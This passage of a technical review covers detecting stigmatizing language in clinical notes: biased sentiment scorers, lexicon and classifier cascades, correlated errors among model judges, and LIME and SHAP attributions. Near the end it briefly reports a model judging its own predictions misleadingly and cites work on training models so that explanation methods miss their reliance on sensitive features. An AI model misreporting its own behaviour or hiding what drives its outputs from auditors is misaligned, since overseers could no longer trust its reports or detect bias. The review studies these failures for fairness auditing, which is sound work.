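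The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that equal sentiment does not show equal care. For example, one patient's instructions might end with "The clinic will call you on Monday to book your blood test" and another's with "Call the clinic to book your blood test". The tone is the same, but the second patient has to arrange the test and is more likely to go without it. Detecting this difference requires comparing the drug, dose, tests and follow-up that each text offers. Counting named entities comes a little closer to this than scoring sentiment does, but a count doesn't show whether the entities are the same.

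Unequal sentiment doesn't show that care is unfair. Bouchard points out that a summary should not vary with a patient's gender, but that clinical advice may legitimately differ. For example, a woman who might become pregnant may need a warning that a drug can harm a fetus, which would probably make her instructions sound more negative than a man's.

### When the scorer is biased

A sentiment gap can also come from the scorer itself. If it marks a text down merely for mentioning a disability, two equally kind answers will get different scores when only one of them mentions a disability.

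Researchers found this fault in several older tools. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested Perspective, which scores online comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. "I am a person" scored 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44, and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. The effect was smaller in longer text. When the team replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with respectful phrases for people with disabilities, the toxicity score rose by 0.007 on average, though by more for some disabilities. Phrases that guidelines advise against raised the score by 0.057, which is arguably appropriate.

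The likely cause is the kind of text in which such words tend to appear. In a public set of comments for training toxicity detectors, people had labeled as toxic 21% of the comments that mention mental illness, compared with 8% of all comments. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were unusually common in the comments about mental illness. A classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the mention of a diagnosis as a sign of abuse.

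Word-based scorers have the same fault for a simpler reason. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, found that TextBlob gave "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.50. They then inserted terms for disabilities into ten sentence patterns, some neutral and some emotional, and measured the average change in score:

| Program | Clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" | Everyday terms, such as "deaf" |
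|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 |

The two programs fail on opposite kinds of terms, which suggests that the error depends on which words each list contains. "Loss" and "depression" are sad words in everyday English, and "blind" is often an insult in a book review. The sentence patterns are artificial, but VADER also gave lower scores to real Reddit and Twitter posts when Venkit and colleagues inserted the terms into them.

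These studies are several years old, and Perspective and similar services may have improved since. But a fixed word list stays the same unless someone edits it, and Hanna and colleagues were still using TextBlob in 2025. Their comparison probably avoided the worst of this problem because every patient had the same diagnosis, but a comparison of patients with and without a disability would not. *AccessEval* (2025), for instance, uses sentiment as one of its measures of bias in models' answers to questions about disability. In such a test, a scorer that subtracts 0.25 from the score of any sentence with a clinical term could create a gap between equally respectful answers.

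Testers can reduce the error by replacing the name of the condition with the same placeholder in both answers before scoring them. Bouchard recommends a similar step for words such as "he" and "she" when measuring how much wording two answers share. Related words such as "wheelchair" would still affect the score, so testers would do well to also run the scorer on a few plainly neutral sentences about each condition before scoring the answers.

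Recent language models may have a milder form of the same fault. In the study by Baes and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overestimated the share of stigmatizing texts by 23 percentage points for schizophrenia, but by only 6 points for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The study had only about 80 texts per condition, and the researchers caution against treating the differences as reliable.

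### Whose reaction the score represents

Even a scorer without these faults would need a definition of "negative", and a doctor and a patient may define it differently. Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Point of View of a Sentiment*, using 39 sentences from psychiatric notes at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. They chose three sentences for each of 13 terms, such as "adamant", "compliant" and "malingering" (faking illness). Ten physicians imagined having written each sentence and labeled their attitude toward the patient as negative, neutral or positive. Ten people without medical training imagined being the patient and labeled how the description made them feel.

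The physicians' majority label was neutral for 54% of the sentences, compared with 44% for the non-physicians. The two groups' majority labels matched for about 80% of sentences (kappa 0.67) and differed for eight. Individual raters agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.32 among physicians and 0.35 among non-physicians. The non-physicians split evenly between neutral and negative on a sentence about a patient who was "adamant" about where he wanted to go, and the lead author chose neutral.

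The groups had different training and answered different questions, so either or both could explain why their labels differed. A physician who imagined being the patient might have chosen the same labels as the non-physicians. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who trains a detector on clinicians' labels alone, since wording that seems neutral to the writer may hurt the person it describes.

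Valentine and colleagues then asked language models to predict the labels from each point of view. GPT-3.5 did best for physicians, and Mistral, a small open model, did best for non-physicians. Both had an F1 of 0.93. But the test set had only 15 sentences, so each score corresponds to about one mistake, and the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. Both the models and the human raters had particular trouble with neutral sentences.

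None of this directly measures what psychiatric patients think. The non-physicians worked at the same research institute, and for privacy reasons the team did not ask whether any of them had a psychiatric diagnosis. A hospital that wants a tone score to represent its patients' reactions would have to ask those patients how they react.

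## Combining word lists with tone and context

Word lists miss demeaning text that contains no listed word, and sentiment scores confuse bad news with disrespect. Because the two methods fail in different ways, a program that uses both might do better than either alone. There are four common designs:

- The "either" rule flags a sentence if the word list or the sentiment score flags it.
- The "both" rule flags a sentence only if the word list and the sentiment score agree.
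- A weighted score turns each signal into a number, adds the numbers and flags the sentence if the total passes a cutoff.
- A cascade uses the word list to find candidates and sends each one to a context classifier, a model that judges a phrase from the text around it.

### A worked case

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences are stigmatizing. A lexicon flags 90% of the stigmatizing sentences and 20% of the others, while a sentiment score flags 60% and 15%. (These rates are invented.) The simplest assumption is that the errors are independent. This means that among the stigmatizing sentences, and separately among the others, a flag from the lexicon makes a flag from the sentiment score neither more nor less likely. The rates for the two simple rules are then

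either: true positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.90)(1 − 0.60) = 0.96; false positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.15) = 0.32

both: true positive rate = 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54; false positive rate = 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

Applied to the 1,000 sentences, they give these results:

| Rule | True flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon alone | 45 | 190 | 5 | 19% |
| Sentiment alone | 30 | about 143 | 20 | 17% |
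| Either | 48 | 304 | 2 | 14% |
| Both | 27 | about 29 | 23 | 49% |

The "either" rule finds three more stigmatizing sentences than the lexicon alone and raises 114 more false alarms. That can be acceptable when a miss matters much more than a false alarm, for example when a researcher is collecting sentences to read or when a flag only starts a second automatic check. It would be a bad way to alert doctors, because they would soon learn to ignore a warning that is wrong about six times in seven.

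The "both" rule suits cases where each flag interrupts someone or changes the text without review. About half its flags are right, but it misses 23 of the 50 stigmatizing sentences. It also misses some kinds of sentence almost completely, such as condescending praise. "Good girl" sounds positive, so the rule would pass it even if the phrase were on the list.

A weighted score can combine the two signals in the same way that a naive Bayes classifier combines words. The ratio for a flag is 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5, from the lexicon and 0.60 / 0.15, or 4, from the sentiment score. The prior odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. If both signals fire and their errors are independent, the odds become

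(1/19) × 4.5 × 4 = 0.95

which is a probability of 49%. (Programs usually add the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.) If only the lexicon fires, the probability is 10%. If only the sentiment score fires, it is 3%, and if neither does, it is 0.3%.

With two yes-or-no signals, the weighted score adds nothing new, because it flags the same sentences as the "both" rule, the lexicon alone or the "either" rule, depending on the cutoff. Weights become useful when a signal varies in strength. For example, a match on "claims" should count for much more than one on "aggressive", which was almost never stigmatizing in Harrigian and colleagues' data. A strongly negative sentence can likewise count for more than a slightly negative one.

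### When both signals make the same mistake

Word lists and tone are probably not independent signals, although assuming that they are makes the arithmetic easier. Zhou and colleagues compared four published lists of stigmatizing terms and looked up every entry in a general sentiment lexicon. The lexicon contained 146 of the 374 entries and classed 115 of those as negative. A harmless use of a listed word will therefore often trigger both signals. For example, "The second antibiotic failed" contains a word from many lists and sounds negative, but it doesn't blame anyone.

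The correlation φ measures how strongly two flags go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose that the lexicon flags a share p₁ of some group of sentences and the sentiment score flags a share p₂. The share that both flag is

p₁p₂ + φ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ]

If φ is 0.4 among the stigmatizing sentences and also among the others, the worked case changes considerably:

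| Rule | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, independent errors | 48 | 304 | 14% |
| Either, φ = 0.4 | 45 | 250 | 15% |
| Both, independent errors | 27 | about 29 | 49% |
| Both, φ = 0.4 | 30 | 83 | 27% |

Adding the sentiment score through the "either" rule now finds no more stigmatizing sentences than the lexicon alone and raises 60 more false alarms. The "both" rule raises almost three times as many false alarms as predicted by the calculation that assumes independence. A weighted score that multiplies the two ratios would still give a probability of 49% when both signals fire, although the true figure is 27%, because it counts much of the same evidence twice.

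Signals can also complement each other. If the sentiment score caught the five sentences that the lexicon misses, the "either" rule would find all 50. Labeled text is needed to tell whether two signals overlap or complement each other. The usual remedy for overlap is to fit all the weights together on such text, for example with logistic regression, which gives a signal less weight when another already provides most of the same information.

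The same problem arises when several language models vote on a text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this to an effective number of independent votes:

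n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the panel on this task and clearly better on two similar ones. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors.

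Leading models from different companies can still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a more varied panel is not always more accurate, since GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% by themselves.

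Neither study is about stigmatizing language, and models' errors in detecting it could be more or less correlated than in those studies. Still, a hospital that uses three leading models to check a note shouldn't treat their agreement as three independent confirmations.

### Sending matches to a context classifier

A cascade avoids much of this difficulty because its classifier only has to separate harmful matches from harmless ones. In the worked case, the lexicon would pass 235 sentences to the classifier, of which 45 are stigmatizing. If the classifier flags 95% of those 45 and 20% of the 190 harmless matches, the cascade produces 43 true flags and 38 false ones, a precision of 53%. The "both" rule finds far fewer stigmatizing sentences, even if its errors are independent. The cascade calculation also doesn't assume independence, provided that the classifier's two rates were measured on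 sentences that contain a listed word.

A cascade can also save a lot of time, because the slow model runs only when the fast word list finds a match. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, about 2% of the Boston notes contained a listed term. Running their fine-tuned model on those notes alone would take about a tenth of a second per note, averaged over all the notes, though a doctor whose note contained a term would still wait 4.8 seconds.

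How often the classifier has to run depends on the list. In their study of AI-drafted notes, Zhou and colleagues found at least one listed term in 21.4% of 66,297 note sections. "Control" and "believes" accounted for just over half of all matches. Both words are usually harmless, so much of the text sent to the classifier would be harmless too. But if "believes" were removed from the list, "patient believes she is in pain" would never reach the classifier.

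The main weakness of a cascade is that the classifier can't recover sentences the list misses. Five stigmatizing sentences in the worked case contain no listed word, so even a perfect classifier would not find them. One solution is to use the "either" rule at the first stage. If errors are independent, 352 sentences would then reach the classifier instead of 235, including 48 of the 50 stigmatizing ones. The "either" rule produces many false alarms, but these matter less when only a program has to process them.

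### Telling the classifier which word to judge

*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, by Isotta Landi, Eugenia Alleva and colleagues, reports the most detailed test of a word list followed by a context classifier. The team started with 62 terms from earlier research. Four people with clinical backgrounds, including a nurse practitioner and a medical student, rated from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 whether each term was stigmatizing and whether it was privileging. The raters agreed 80% of the time about stigma but only 48% about privilege. The team kept the 55 terms that averaged 2.5 or lower on at least one scale, including "groomed", which did so on both.

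The researchers then searched 225,103 notes about childbirth from Mount Sinai in New York and sampled 1,015 passages, each with a listed word at its center. They also took five passages for each of the 55 words from a Boston hospital's discharge notes, which covered many specialties. Three annotators with clinical expertise labeled the passages as stigmatizing, privileging or neutral. Their agreement on 100 passages that all three labeled was high, at 0.86 after correcting for chance.

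| Label | New York childbirth notes | Boston discharge notes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54% | 60% |
| Privileging | 27% | 13% |
| Stigmatizing | 19% | 27% |

More than half of the matches therefore conveyed no judgment of the patient, even though people had rated every term as loaded. They had rated "happy" as strongly privileging, but in "Happy to cover regional analgesia" it describes an anesthetist's willingness to help. "Difficult" was neutral in "a difficult extraction" and stigmatizing in "a difficult historian". The share of stigmatizing matches is much lower than the 64% Harrigian and colleagues found, partly because the two lists differ.

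Landi and colleagues compared several classifiers on these passages. They gave some models only the passage and told others which listed word to judge. The scores are macro F1 over the three labels:

| Classifier | New York | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, prompted with the passage only | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3, prompted with the word named | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3, word named, optimized prompt with examples | 0.84 | 0.59 |
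| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned, word named | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned, word named | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Naming the word more than doubled Llama's score without any training. A prompt could do this with a line such as "Word: unwilling" before the passage. But the instruction also changed, from requesting the valence of the passage to requesting the valence of the word in context. The annotators had seen the word highlighted, so the new instruction matched their task much better. In an invented passage such as "pleasant but noncompliant", a model has no way to determine which judgment to report unless someone names the word. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model's understanding of stigma improved. This hardly matters for a cascade, because the lexicon match always identifies the word, and adding it to the prompt takes almost no extra work.

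After fine-tuning, naming the word mattered much less. GatorTron, a model trained on clinical text, scored 0.95 without the word and 0.96 with it, probably because it had already learned what to look for from its training examples. GatorTron has 345 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for the larger Llama, so a hospital could run it cheaply on its own computers. The New York test set contained only about 200 passages, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the fine-tuned models mean little.

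The scores fell sharply on the Boston notes. GatorTron's went from 0.96 to 0.66, which Landi and colleagues describe as a 44% drop, although it is closer to 31%. Fine-tuning also lost most of its advantage. The best prompted model, a medical version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.62, and the small fine-tuned Llama scored lower than the large prompted one. "Fine-tune, don't prompt" is good advice for a hospital that can label passages from its own notes, but these results give little reason to prefer another hospital's fine-tuned detector to a well-prompted general model.

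Landi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences between medical specialties. Many errors occurred in psychiatric text, and some words had meanings that were new to the model. For example, "angry" was always stigmatizing in the New York passages but sometimes neutral in Boston. This explanation is plausible, but the hospital and the sampling also changed. The team drew the New York passages at random, so common words dominated, while every word counted equally in Boston. Thirteen of the Boston words had not occurred in the New York notes.

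The researchers also trained models on the Boston passages and tested them in New York. The best GatorTron version's score fell only from 0.80 to 0.71, which they take as evidence that varied training data helps a detector generalize. But the starting score is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.91, so the true drop might be larger or close to zero. As in Harrigian and colleagues' data, every passage contains a listed word, so these scores don't measure how well the models detect biased language that the list would miss.

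### The effect of settings

Prompting a general model requires no training, but the results can depend heavily on choices that look minor. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested this on 3,643 notes about patients who had complications in the hospital, such as falls, infections or pressure ulcers. Human annotators had labeled 1,783 of the notes as stigmatizing. The researchers asked two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to answer with a single letter, S for stigmatizing or N for not.

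They varied two settings. One was whether the prompt contained six labeled examples, three of each kind. The other was the temperature, a number that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, which they set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. With two models, this made 12 configurations. The table shows four of them, along with the flags that each would produce in 1,000 notes if 50 were stigmatizing:

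| Model | Examples | Temperature | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | True and false flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | yes | 0.25 | 94.1% | 52.6% | 70.2% | 47 and 500 |
| 8 billion | no | 0.25 | 15.2% | 1.7% | 57.6% | 8 and 16 |
| 3 billion | yes | 0.75 | 38.2% | 9.0% | 65.1% | 19 and 86 |
| 3 billion | no | 0.25 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 51.9% | 1 and 3 |

The true positive rate ranged from 2% to 94%, while accuracy ranged only from 52% to 70%. A hospital that compared only accuracy would not notice that one configuration flags nearly everything and another almost nothing. The most accurate configuration would be impractical because it would raise 500 false alarms per 1,000 notes.

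Examples had the largest effect. At the lowest temperature, they raised the larger model's true positive rate from 15% to 94%, but also raised its false positive rate from under 2% to 53%. The examples therefore mostly made the model more likely to label any text as stigmatizing. The prompt didn't define stigmatizing language, which may have left the models without a clear standard. In the study by Baes and colleagues, examples and decision rules had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced fewer false positives but missed more stigmatizing texts. The direction of the effect seems hard to predict without testing.

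Temperature mattered less. For the small model with examples, raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the true positive rate from 29% to 38%. For the larger model with examples, the rate fell from 94% to 91%. Xavier and colleagues suggest that randomness helps a small model make broader associations. There is a simpler explanation. If d is the model's raw score for S minus its raw score for N, the probability of answering S at temperature T is

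P(S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

A higher temperature moves this probability toward one half. For a note with d = −1, the model answers S 2% of the time at temperature 0.25 and 21% of the time at 0.75. A model that nearly always answers N will therefore flag more notes at a higher temperature, whether or not they are stigmatizing, and a model that usually answers S will flag fewer. In the published results, false positive rates move in the same direction as true positive rates, as this explanation predicts.

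A program can avoid the problem by reading d directly instead of letting the model pick a letter. A hospital could then choose its own cutoff or include d in a weighted score. Xavier and colleagues recorded only the letters, so they could not test other cutoffs.

They also report that accuracy varied with the type of note, from 56% for care plans to 69% for notes by emergency department staff, and suggest that the informal language of emergency notes is easier to judge. But averaged over the 12 configurations, the models found similar shares of the stigmatizing notes in both types, 35% for care plans and 39% for emergency notes, with similar false positive rates. The main difference was that 60% of the care plans were stigmatizing, compared with 33% of the emergency notes. Models that miss most stigmatizing notes will have lower accuracy where such notes are more common. If the same share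 of care plans as emergency notes had been stigmatizing, accuracy on care plans would have been about 70%.

Both Llama models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how today's best models would perform. The study also ran each configuration only once. With newer models too, a prompted detector's error rates probably depend on the whole configuration, including the examples and the temperature. A hospital that changes any of these should measure the rates again.

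### A system with four kinds of checks

Some developers have built combined checks into complete medical systems. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Medical AI* (Nourmohammadi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that answers medical questions using several components, called agents. A fine-tuned LLaMA model drafts an answer, another component searches the PubMed database for relevant research, and a DeepSeek R1 model revises the text. A human expert can review answers that the system marks as uncertain or possibly biased.

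The bias check starts with a list of sensitive medical terms and phrases. A sentiment classifier also looks for answers that sound too positive, too negative or alarmist. Under the "either" rule, a flag from the list or the classifier leads to a rewrite or expert review. The system then uses LIME and SHAP, which assign each word a share of a detector's score, to show which words may have caused the problem. This is useful to a reviewer, but LIME and SHAP only explain the detector's output, so a word highlighted by both is not further evidence of bias.

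When the sentiment check finds a strong tone, the system rewrites the answer to make it more neutral. Accurate medical answers are often negative, so a rewrite might blur a clear statement that a disease is usually fatal. An expert can override the rewrite for warnings about critical conditions.

In the terms used here, the approach of Nourmohammadi and colleagues is post-hoc correction before delivery, although they say it moves from correcting bias afterward to "real-time bias prevention during response generation". The word list and the sentiment classifier scan a complete response, and a flag triggers a rewrite. This may still protect the reader, who sees only the revised answer, but it can't prevent the model from writing the biased text. The process also isn't fast, taking 36.5 seconds on average without expert review, including about 15 seconds for the revision by DeepSeek.

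The paper gives no true or false positive rate for the bias check. Its reported 87% accuracy is for answers to medical questions, and Nourmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system still needs a full test on a large set of questions. As evidence that the check works, they cite logs in which it flagged absolutist language or unsuitable sentiment. In one case, it flagged text that DeepSeek had already revised, with the log message "Bias detected in the refined response". Without labeled examples, nobody can tell how often these flags are right, or whether the word list and the sentiment classifier together do better than the list alone.

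The researchers did not test whether the system works equally well for different groups of patients either. They call this a critical gap and explain that medical data sets with demographic labels are hard to obtain. But because the system answers questions, the team could run a first test without patient records by writing counterfactual pairs of questions and comparing the answers and flags.

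## Explaining why a text was flagged

If a detector returns only a score for a note, such as 0.7, the clinician can't tell which words to reconsider, and the developer can't tell whether the detector responded to demeaning wording or to something irrelevant. A word list can show the term that matched, but a trained classifier combines all the words in a calculation too long for anyone to follow. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP therefore estimate how much each word contributed to the score.

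In a system like that of Nourmohammadi and colleagues, LIME and SHAP can show why the detector flagged "noncompliant", but not why the drafting model wrote it, because neither method runs the drafting model.

### Deleting words to measure their effect

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's scores. It has four steps:

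1. Make many copies of the text and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the detector on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score from the words that remain.

The formula in the last step is

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if the copy still contains the i-th word and 0 if it does not. The number wᵢ is that word's share. LIME chooses the shares that make this sum as small as possible:

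Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²,  with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the detector's real score for a copy, D(z) is the copy's distance from the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of words with a nonzero share so that a person can understand the result. The formula only has to be accurate for texts close to the original, and it may be badly wrong about others.

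Ribeiro and colleagues showed why this is useful with a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A stigma detector could make a similar mistake by learning to flag the standard heading of an addiction clinic's notes.

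### Dividing the score between words

Suppose that a note contains the words "noncompliant" and "refused", and that a detector gives these invented scores when one or both are deleted:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "Noncompliant" only | 0.6 |
| "Refused" only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.7 |

"Noncompliant" raises the score by 0.5 if it comes first, but by only 0.3 if "refused" is already there. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, averages over the possible orders:

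"noncompliant": (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4

"refused": (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2

The shares add up to 0.6, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.7. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text of M words, the share of word i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S runs over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and f(S) is the score when only those words are present. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. For a text of two words, this fraction is always ½.

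Lundberg and Lee show that only this way of adding up word shares meets three conditions: the shares sum to the total, an absent word gets nothing, and a word's share does not fall if the detector changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

LIME's shares usually don't meet all three. In the two-word case, suppose the full text has a weight of 1, each text with one deletion ½, and the text with both deletions ¼. LIME then gives "noncompliant" 0.37 and "refused" 0.17, which add up to only 0.53. LIME gives more weight to texts close to the original, where each word adds less because the other is usually present. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, fits the same kind of formula as LIME but with weights that produce Shapley values.

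Neither method can show with single-word shares that two words are harmful only in combination. If a text scores 0.1 with neither "poor" nor "historian", 0.1 with either word alone, and 0.7 with "poor historian", SHAP gives each word a share of 0.3. A reader can't tell from these shares whether each word is mildly demeaning or only the phrase is. *xList-Hate* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism about hate-speech detectors, arguing that word shares don't show how factors such as dehumanization and endorsement combine to produce a verdict.

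### What an explanation costs

Each altered copy of the text requires another run of the detector. For a 20-word sentence, the number of runs varies enormously:

| Method | Detector runs |
|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time (occlusion) | 21 |
| LIME with 128 copies | 128 |
| LIME with 5,000 copies | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 |

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the words, so each additional word doubles the work. Programs therefore approximate them from a sample of subsets. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on 5,000 copies with a fast classifier and got an explanation on a laptop in under three seconds. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, limited LIME to 128 copies for efficiency.

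With a slow detector, even 128 copies take a long time to score. At the speed of Sethi and colleagues' fine-tuned model, scoring 128 copies of a note one after another would take about ten minutes, and 5,000 would take almost seven hours. Processing many copies at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Integrated Gradients often needs less computation. It measures how the score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word, along a path from a blank input to the real one. Qureshi and colleagues used only 15 steps along this path. However, the method requires access to the detector's internals.

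Attribution takes too much computation to suit a check on every token. A detector that runs after each token of a 300-token answer runs 300 times, and explaining every score with 128 copies would add 38,400 runs. The safety probes that do run on every token mostly reuse numbers the model has already computed. Explaining every score would also be of little use, since the score alone is enough to decide whether to stop the text, and nobody would read 300 explanations of an unfinished answer.

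Attribution is much better suited to reviewing flags. The invented detector described earlier flagged 285 of 4,000 notes, so only 7% of the notes would need an explanation. A program could prepare each explanation before the reviewer opens the note.

### Explanations that mislead

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the detector computes, and plausible if it highlights the words a person would choose. It can have one property without the other. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is arguably worse than none, because it makes a bad detector look sensible.

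The usual test of faithfulness is to delete the highlighted words and measure how far the detector's confidence falls. Qureshi and colleagues ran this test on classifiers for hateful and offensive posts, using English posts in which people had marked the words that justified the label. One of their methods for highlighting words was attention, which uses the weights a network gives to different words when it combines information from them.

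| Method | Overlap with words people marked (F1) | Fall in confidence after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Attention was the most plausible method, but Integrated Gradients found words that mattered more to the classifier. LIME did badly on both measures, though the comparison was not entirely fair. The team trained a separate classifier for each method and rewarded the classifier when its explanations matched the human marks, so the classifiers differed as well as the explanations. LIME was also limited to fewer than ten highlighted words, while the other methods could highlight up to 25, and deleting more words tends to lower the classifier's score further. In a second set of posts that mixed Hindi and English, LIME's top words matched the human marks best.

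LIME, many versions of SHAP and the faithfulness test all rely on deleting words. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that this produces broken text, such as "movie bad" from "The movie was bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may score such fragments unpredictably. Deletion can even reverse the meaning of a clinical note, since removing "not" from "not combative" turns it into an accusation.

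They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. With only 20 versions of each text, this improved on ordinary LIME's ranking of the words people had marked by 34% for film reviews and 87% for hateful and offensive posts. But agreement with human marks tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the classifier decided. The team also used only 50 texts per task, all of which the classifier had judged correctly, so the results don't cover false alarms, the flags a reviewer most needs to understand.

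Even measures of plausibility can disagree. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compared several of these measures for hate-speech detectors and found a correlation of 0.01 between two that both score how well an explanation matches the words people marked. An explanation method can therefore rank high or low depending on which measure its developers report.

Agreement between LIME and SHAP is also weak evidence that a classifier has learned the right thing. *Ben-Misandry* (2026) describes a detector of hatred toward men in Bengali comments, for which both methods picked out the same top words. In one comment, the top word was "custody". The paper warns that this shows consistency with the artificial comments in its dataset, not an understanding of misandry. Both methods explain the same classifier, so they can agree perfectly even when it is wrong. If it has learned to treat "custody" as a sign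 of hatred, it might flag a father's polite question about a custody hearing, and both methods would highlight that word.

In such a case, the explanation would be useful because it would expose the mistake. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) looked for such mistakes in a toxicity classifier for comments on news sites. The classifier was 94% accurate but found only 62% of the toxic comments. When it wrongly flagged a comment, SHAP sometimes attributed the score mainly to a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. Integrated Gradients spread the score over more words, which made its explanations harder to use. For one harmless comment, it ranked "away", "war" and "to" highest. They discuss selected examples, so the study doesn't show how common each kind of error is.

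### Can attributions reveal a biased detector?

Attributions might also expose a biased detector, like the toxicity scorer that reacted to mentions of disability. A large share of the attribution on a word such as "Muslim" should be a warning. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this more thoroughly than earlier studies in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, using 16 variants of attribution methods and two large sets of online comments.

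For each comment, the team recorded the largest share of the attribution that the method gave to any word for a race, gender or religion. They then replaced those words with words for another group and measured how much the classifier's probability changed. If attributions reveal bias, comments with large shares should also have large changes in probability.

The better methods passed this test for most groups. Occlusion worked best for BERT, a small network the team trained for the task. For Qwen3-4B, a language model they prompted to detect hate speech, the best methods measured how sensitive the score was to a word, but not whether the word raised or lowered it. Related methods designed to track the direction did considerably worse.

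Wang and colleagues also asked two language models to judge whether Qwen3-4B's predictions relied on bias or stereotypes. They compared these judgments with a simple rule that flagged the half of the predictions with the largest shares for words about race. In the table, "movement" is the average change in probability, in percentage points, after swapping the group:

| Source of the flag | Flagged, of 4,000 | Movement if flagged | Movement if not flagged |
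|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Attribution rule | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's judgments of its own predictions were misleading, since the predictions it called biased barely moved. GPT-OSS-120B did better but missed most of the problem. The attribution rule separated the predictions almost perfectly on average, but this probably overstates how well it works. When a classifier is nearly certain, its sensitivities and movements both tend to be small, so the rule may partly detect uncertainty. When the team analysed each racial group and verdict (toxic or not) separately, the correlation between the rule's flags and the movements averaged only 0.19.

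Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. It worked better to swap the groups named in a few hundred test comments and measure how much the predictions changed. For the prompted language models, this method ranked the candidates perfectly. It also takes less computation than most attribution methods, so a hospital that already knows which words to swap should use it to compare classifiers. Attributions are more useful for finding suspicious words that nobody thought to test, although Wang and colleagues did not test this use because they examined only a fixed list of identity words.

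Developers can also train a classifier to rely less on identity words by penalizing large shares for them. In the study, this reduced several kinds of bias with little loss of accuracy. But it made some explanations, especially those based on attention, much less able to reveal the remaining bias, though occlusion still worked. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people deliberately trained models so that explanation methods would not detect their use of sensitive features. A vendor's explanation that shows little reliance on identity words is therefore weak evidence that a detector is fair.

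### Why the model wrote the text

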